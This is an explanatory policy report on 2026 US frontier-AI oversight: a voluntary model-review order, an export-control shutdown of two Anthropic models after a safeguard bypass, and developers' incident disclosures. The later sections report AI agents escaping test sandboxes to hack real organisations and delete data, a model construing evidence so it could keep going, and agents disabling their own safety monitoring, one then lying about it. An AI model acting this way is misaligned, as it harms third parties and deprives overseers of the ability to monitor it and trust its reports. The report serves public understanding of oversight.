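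In early May Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, compared the expected process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that opposes heavy regulation, replied that this would upend Trump's pro-growth policy. By then the administration had asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, although it had not yet written any rules for controlling access to models.

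### The signing that Trump called off

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to see Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* puts the conversation on the previous evening.

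Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Politico also reported a more trivial explanation, that several chief executives could not attend and had planned to send deputies.

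The leaked draft let developers choose whether to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before wider release, and it already ruled out using the section to create a licensing system. Sacks' fear that review would become mandatory was therefore about what later officials might do, much like Kratsios' argument from the history of nuclear power.

The length of the review was a more practical problem. Chilson had pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent 90 days in review, testers would have had about six models to examine at once, or about two if each review took 30 days. An office the size of CAISI could hardly have tested six thoroughly.

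Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted more regulation. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The main change from the leaked draft was a shorter maximum review, cut from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the framework voluntary. But the May draft was already voluntary, so if Sacks won that point, he won it before the cancelled ceremony. A comment in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won on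 timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

### How the review works

Much of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about the government's own cyber defences. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to help companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 covers the review of frontier models.

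Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the most important role because its director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not make clear whether the determination means setting the threshold, judging individual models or both.

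The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not define a trusted partner, but it mentions protecting critical infrastructure, and an earlier section suggests giving covered models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities where appropriate.

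The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks on 1 October and to everyone on 15 October, the government's access could start on 1 September, 44 days before the public release. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered officials two days of access would also comply.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only section 3, and the order separately preserves all the powers agencies already had under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

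Section 3 would not require a developer to add a safeguard or postpone a model's release, even if the NSA found the model extremely dangerous.

### How it differs from Biden's order

PPC Land called the 2026 order a "full circle" from the order Trump had revoked. Both orders are meant to let the government see dangerous models early, but they work very differently.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
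|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory reports from developers above the threshold | Voluntary access to models |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Criteria | Public, based mainly on computing power | Classified, based on tests of the model |
| Power to halt a model | None | None |

Trump's order avoids the main weakness of Biden's computing threshold, because a test of hacking ability can identify a dangerous model even if the developer trained it with little computing power. It also offers officials access to the model itself instead of a written report.

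A developer could work out for itself whether it had crossed Biden's threshold, but it may have to ask the government whether it has crossed Trump's. A company that would prefer not to know can choose not to ask. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model that skipped the review should have gone through it.

The narrow range of risks the order covers is a more serious weakness. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not meet a threshold based on cyber capabilities. Officials would have to learn about it through CAISI's own agreements with developers. The same is true of a model that deceived the people running it, unless it was also very good at hacking.

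### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many observers had expected to read it, because the order made the benchmark secret but did not require the same for the framework. But a White House official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

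On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also names Microsoft. Companies the White House had not invited did not learn what the framework contained.

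The public knows about the framework only through leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It reportedly defines neither criterion clearly, but the risks could include weapons as well as hacking, which would make the framework broader than the order. Officials from several offices take part in the review, during which models stay in high-security environments that log everyone who uses them.

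The framework also limits employees' access, which Nolan took to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use the model while the government examined it. If he is right, the framework addresses a danger that most proposals overlook, the harm a company can do with a model it has not released. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in an incident involving an unreleased model.

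Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testers then see a model close to the one customers will get, but they have little time to ask for changes and cannot influence its training. Commerce's 2024 draft rule would have given testers much earlier notice.

The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because developers cannot recall an open model once it is released, so a review beforehand is especially valuable. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, but American developers of open models might. Nolan found the industry divided about whether the exclusion helps developers of open models. Some expected fewer obstacles, while others feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government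 approval.

The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right was by then calling for its publication. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No list of trusted partners had appeared either.

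### Too weak or too secret

The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing the government's reliance on voluntary testing and its move from AI safety to security. It warned that reviewers could miss dangerous models if major developers refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days was too short. It also noted that gathering details of powerful models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

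The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was more concerned about the NSA's role. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objected that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking, since they have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital or bank could see whether it qualified.

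Publishing those criteria would take little effort and reveal nothing about how to build a cyberweapon. The research centres would also be an improvement, and they would be independent of the developers. But they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking.

The NSA's interests may also affect its judgement. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model for spying might be reluctant to recommend changes that weaken the model's hacking ability. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations instead, and Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that the job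 belongs in a civilian agency. The public could question CAISI more easily, although its 2026 experience suggests the White House can silence it too.

### Did the order go too far?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had welcomed Vance's Paris speech, complained to Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

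Officials' conduct that summer supports this charge, though the wording of the order does not. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model. The company had planned to offer it to everyone but agreed to a government request to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay lasted 12 days and came before the framework was finished.

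The Center for American Progress thinks that OpenAI gave in because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but OpenAI may also have had other reasons to agree, such as keeping good relations with a large customer. A single case cannot show what would happen to a company that refused. Still, a request is less voluntary when the official making it can turn to another law, and the companies knew that Commerce had just done so.

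Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that rejecting even a voluntary process would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would get access through private arrangements, on terms that varied by case, and would probably overreact after a serious attack. This is a good argument for having a process, but a secret framework keeps many of the same problems. Without public criteria, an administration could give early access to its political allies or hold back a company it disliked, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

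The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Such a law would give officials more formal authority than section 3 does, but a developer would know what officials could order and how to challenge it.

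## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control law independent of Biden's Executive Order 14110, so it kept this power after Trump revoked that order.

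### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

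Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the letter. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

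Negotiations began almost at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use the model too. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

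Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. In its own, more detailed account, Anthropic said it had promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also committed to working towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

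### A grave failure or a narrow flaw

David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass made a cyberweapon usable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort when it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

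Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic had also warned at launch that no developer could yet prevent every bypass. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way.

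The published evidence on severity favours Anthropic, although Anthropic produced most of it. The company tried to reproduce the Amazon researchers' most serious result with eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government has published no assessment of its own.

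The settlement is also more consistent with a narrow flaw than a grave one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often, and Commerce lifted the controls. Nobody claimed that the filter would stop every future bypass, so officials must have accepted that some would remain possible.

Officials have the stronger case about the refusal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, repeated in October that Anthropic had declined to pull the model back, and said the controls followed within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic did not address this claim in either of its statements. Anthropic may have been right that the flaw was minor, but officials had to decide before anyone had thoroughly checked the finding, and the company's own warnings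 about Mythos gave them reason for caution. A few days' pause for testing would have been easy to defend.

The order Commerce wrote is harder to defend because it sorted users by nationality. It barred a security engineer at a British hospital from using Fable 5 but would have allowed an American criminal to continue. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. It also cut off foreign researchers on Anthropic's staff who might have helped repair the safeguards.

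### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Some observers thought the letter was a punishment. The Pentagon had wanted the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using the models and defence contractors from using them in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

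Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the first reading by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

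But two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Commerce also settled with Anthropic in under three weeks, while in October the Pentagon was still refusing to take the company back. Commerce therefore seems more likely to have acted on a specific security worry than as part of a coordinated campaign. Even so, it had published no test that Fable 5 had failed and other models had passed, so it could not easily refute the charge of favouritism.

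### How export law reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate technology exports to protect national security, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a public list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The detailed rules are in the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations.

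If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on its staff, the regulations treat this as an export to India, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, which is how Lutnick's letter could cover Anthropic's employees in San Francisco.

Commerce normally publishes a rule before requiring a licence for a new kind of product. With an "is informed" letter, the department can instead privately tell one company that a particular transaction needs a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step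 towards a public rule. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter required an "individually-validated license" for each export "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In practice the requirement was a ban, because a company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can hardly apply and wait for a licence for each foreign user, as a chipmaker can for a single Chinese customer.

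Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **Emerging technology.** The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- **Foreign military intelligence.** The regulations let Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

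Fear of Chinese or Russian spies could explain a ban on users in those countries, but Lutnick also cut off users in Canada and Japan. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

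### Whether remote use is an export

Even if Commerce can control an AI model as a technology, it still has to show that a foreign customer who types a question receives an export. That would be easy to show if the customer copied the model's weights, because they would then have the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and the customer gets back only an answer.

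Commerce's past positions count against it. It advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a "release", because potential access reveals nothing.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible answer based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Commerce could argue that access therefore gives away the technology bit by bit, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds that an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If the chance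 of slow, difficult extraction does not make ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot one.

Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which might include an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack. This is probably the department's most promising argument, since the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and the letter also stopped a French student from using Fable 5 to check an essay. To defend the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed facts.

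In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question by letting Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June, and Mayer Brown took it as a sign that Commerce lacked this authority. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no judge ruled on the argument.

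### The published rule that Commerce did not enforce

When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, it already had a public control on model weights, Biden's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), though some accounts date the rule's end to Trump's first days in office. The bureau objected that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

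GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect despite this announcement, because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to withdraw it. Officials could in principle have resumed enforcing the control on weights in June. That would have restricted sending the weights abroad or releasing them to foreign staff, but it would not have kept ordinary customers from using Fable 5.

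Commerce formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement addresses remote access to chips by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the licence covers the physical shipment of chips, Commerce did not have to decide whether using a computer from abroad is itself an export. The status of remote access to a model is as uncertain as it was in June.

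### A halt without a published standard or procedure

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He testified that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences, but one department can issue an "is informed" letter alone.

When a committee member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He added that CAISI carried out such assessments for Commerce. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards. The two accounts could both be true if CAISI changed its view after further testing, but the public cannot check,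 because no reasons were published for either the evaluation or the letter.

Commerce had set no level of danger at which a model must come offline, no deadline for reviewing the ban and no special route of appeal, so Anthropic had to negotiate with officials to find out what would satisfy them. The company could have sued, but a court case would have taken time, and Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public. It had good reason to settle even if it expected to win. Lutnick later wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), the language an official would use to describe a licensing system.

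Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common way to rate bypasses. Their proposal would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. A scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June. But the companies that sell the models are writing it, and a score cannot determine how much risk the public should accept. The bills then before Congress would have left that decision to the government, with written findings and court review.

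The settlement gave the government some of what it had lost when Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement. Anthropic now shares information about safeguards and misuse, and gives officials early access to its strongest models. These are promises by one company, but it has more reason to keep them than companies had to keep the voluntary agreements of 2024, because Commerce could send another letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review in Trump's June order. Michael, whose duties on a White House task force include how developers report incidents, agreed in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line.

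Some members of the House committee disliked this approach. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. When a Republican asked about the bureau's priorities, Kessler said that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. That may be true of many regulations, but without a published rule to plan around, companies can only guess when the next letter will come.

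### The finding came from outside

Commerce issued the order only after another company reported that people had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's own risk disclosures had not prompted one. Officials responded to its April announcement about Mythos with meetings, a request to limit access and a voluntary review. In June, Anthropic warned that people would get around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government let the release go ahead.

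That order of events can be sensible, because a demonstration shows officials that a particular safeguard has failed, while every frontier developer could truthfully give a general warning about bypasses. But it means the government depended on Amazon to look for the problem and pass it on. If the researchers had told only Anthropic, no federal law would have required Anthropic to tell anyone else.

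The disclosures still contributed to what followed by making the government's fears more credible. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves" by describing its product as a munition. The danger is that other developers will learn to say less about what their models can do. Outsiders can expose a company that does this, but only once they have access to the model, which is usually after release.

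### Other federal powers that officials could try

Export control is one of several older powers that officials might turn against a dangerous model. None of them depends on Executive Order 14110.

| Power | Possible use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public export-control list | Require licences for all models above a stated level of capability | The same doubt about remote use |
| Economic sanctions | Stop certain foreigners from using American cloud services | Congress protected "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
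| Executive Order 13873 on technology supply chains | Block technology linked to foreign adversaries | Its purpose is to control imports |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from developers | Its main purpose is to secure supplies, which suits a halt poorly |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers | Sue a developer that misleads customers about safety | Hard to use against a company that describes a danger honestly |
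| Pentagon supply-chain designation | Keep a developer's models out of military work | Other customers can still use them |
| Criminal law | Prosecute people who use AI for hacking or fraud | Usually applies only after a crime |

The export-control list is the best of these options for a general rule. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could use the list's temporary 0Y521 category once it had identified which technical features of a model concerned it. Every developer would then know which models the rule covered, and officials would have to treat similar models alike.

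Harvard Law Review concluded that neither sanctions nor the supply-chain order clearly supports a directive like the one Anthropic received, although existing sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Michael named the Justice Department as another source of pressure on developers, but so far the instructions it has received on AI are mostly about users. Trump's June order directed the department to prioritize prosecuting cybercrime committed with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

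Each of these powers applies only when something specific is involved, such as a foreign user, a misled customer, a government contract or a crime, and some dangers involve none of these. If a developer disclosed that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, Commerce would have a fairly good case for another letter, because officials already use such letters to keep technology away from foreign weapons programmes. If the developer instead disclosed that an unreleased model was deceiving the company's staff, a letter could bar foreign employees from accessing the model, but American employees could keep running it.

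## What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 and how federal officials responded

The shutdown of Fable 5 was the strongest federal action against a frontier model in 2025 or 2026, but officials usually responded less forcefully to developers' disclosures. They did not publicly reply to two warnings about biological weapons in 2025. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems. Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. In his statements, he went from dismissing fears about AI as a "hoax" to accepting some guardrails, though not strict regulation.

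### Two biological warnings in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, according to Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company's policy requires such safeguards if a model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is well short of that capability. Anthropic had cleared its previous model, but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection.

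The safeguards included filters that check questions and answers as they pass through the model, and more than 100 security controls against theft of its weights. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers. The weights make up a very large file, so copying them would take a thief a long time and give the company a better chance of noticing. Anthropic aimed to stop the model from guiding someone through a long series of steps, rather than to block every isolated fact about weapons.

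The House passed Trump's budget bill, with its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, on the day Anthropic's warning came out, so members can hardly have considered the warning before they voted. The Senate had almost six weeks to consider it before removing the ban, but the warning does not seem to have played much part in the debate.

OpenAI took a similar precaution on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can run programs for a user. The tool also combines web research with control of a browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level that means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do so. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed out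 that this was the first launch to which the company had applied that level. Nolan (2025) reported the warning in the business press the next day, in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*.

The White House published the AI Action Plan six days after OpenAI's launch. The plan warned that frontier models might help people build biological weapons, but this was probably not a response to either company, because Trump had commissioned the plan in January.

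There is no public record of a federal official asking Anthropic or OpenAI for the evidence behind these decisions, or of an agency issuing advice in response to them. CAISI had agreements with both companies and may have discussed the findings privately. Officials' silence was also easier to defend then than it would be today, because both companies lacked proof and had already added safeguards. Even the Biden administration's reporting requirement might not have produced more information, because it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is not clear that either model exceeded that threshold.

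### Anthropic's four incidents

The 2026 disclosures described things that models had already done. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then began searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident, which the first search had missed, came to light in August.

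In each test, Anthropic asked the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records.
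- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, but stopped once it realised that they were real.

Such behaviour was rare, with the first search finding break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and neither had Anthropic until it went looking. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A legal deadline for reporting, whether 72 hours or 15 days, does little good in such a case because the period begins only when the company learns what happened.

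Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was the main cause and the models had behaved more or less as intended. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems around them were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this.

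By September, Anthropic had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and altered the evidence it saw, for a second report. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same computer output without the earlier reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

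Anthropic still found no sign that its models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals of their own. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company was cautious about these figures because a model may act differently when a test really is a simulation.

The revision matters to officials who rely on developers' reports because it shows that an honest first report can be wrong about the most important point. Anyone who read only the July account had good reason to treat the affair as a contractor's mistake. Six weeks later, Anthropic described a fault in the model itself that its pre-release testing had not revealed. The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public.

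Anthropic hired METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate and gave it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. A government testing centre could have done the same work. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so the public does not know whether it examined any of these cases.

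### Meta, Google and OpenAI

In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a similar case. In September, the Indian Express covered one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. By then, four rival companies had had comparable accidents, which makes it hard to blame a single careless laboratory.

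OpenAI disclosed the most. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company that searches harder will find more cases, so the high count does not prove that OpenAI's models are worse.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

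On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI suggested this might be a "benign" form of persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory. These cases seem to have harmed nobody outside the company, but they may be the most worrying. A developer learns about most incidents from its own monitoring, so an agent that weakens the monitoring can leave the company with nothing to disclose.

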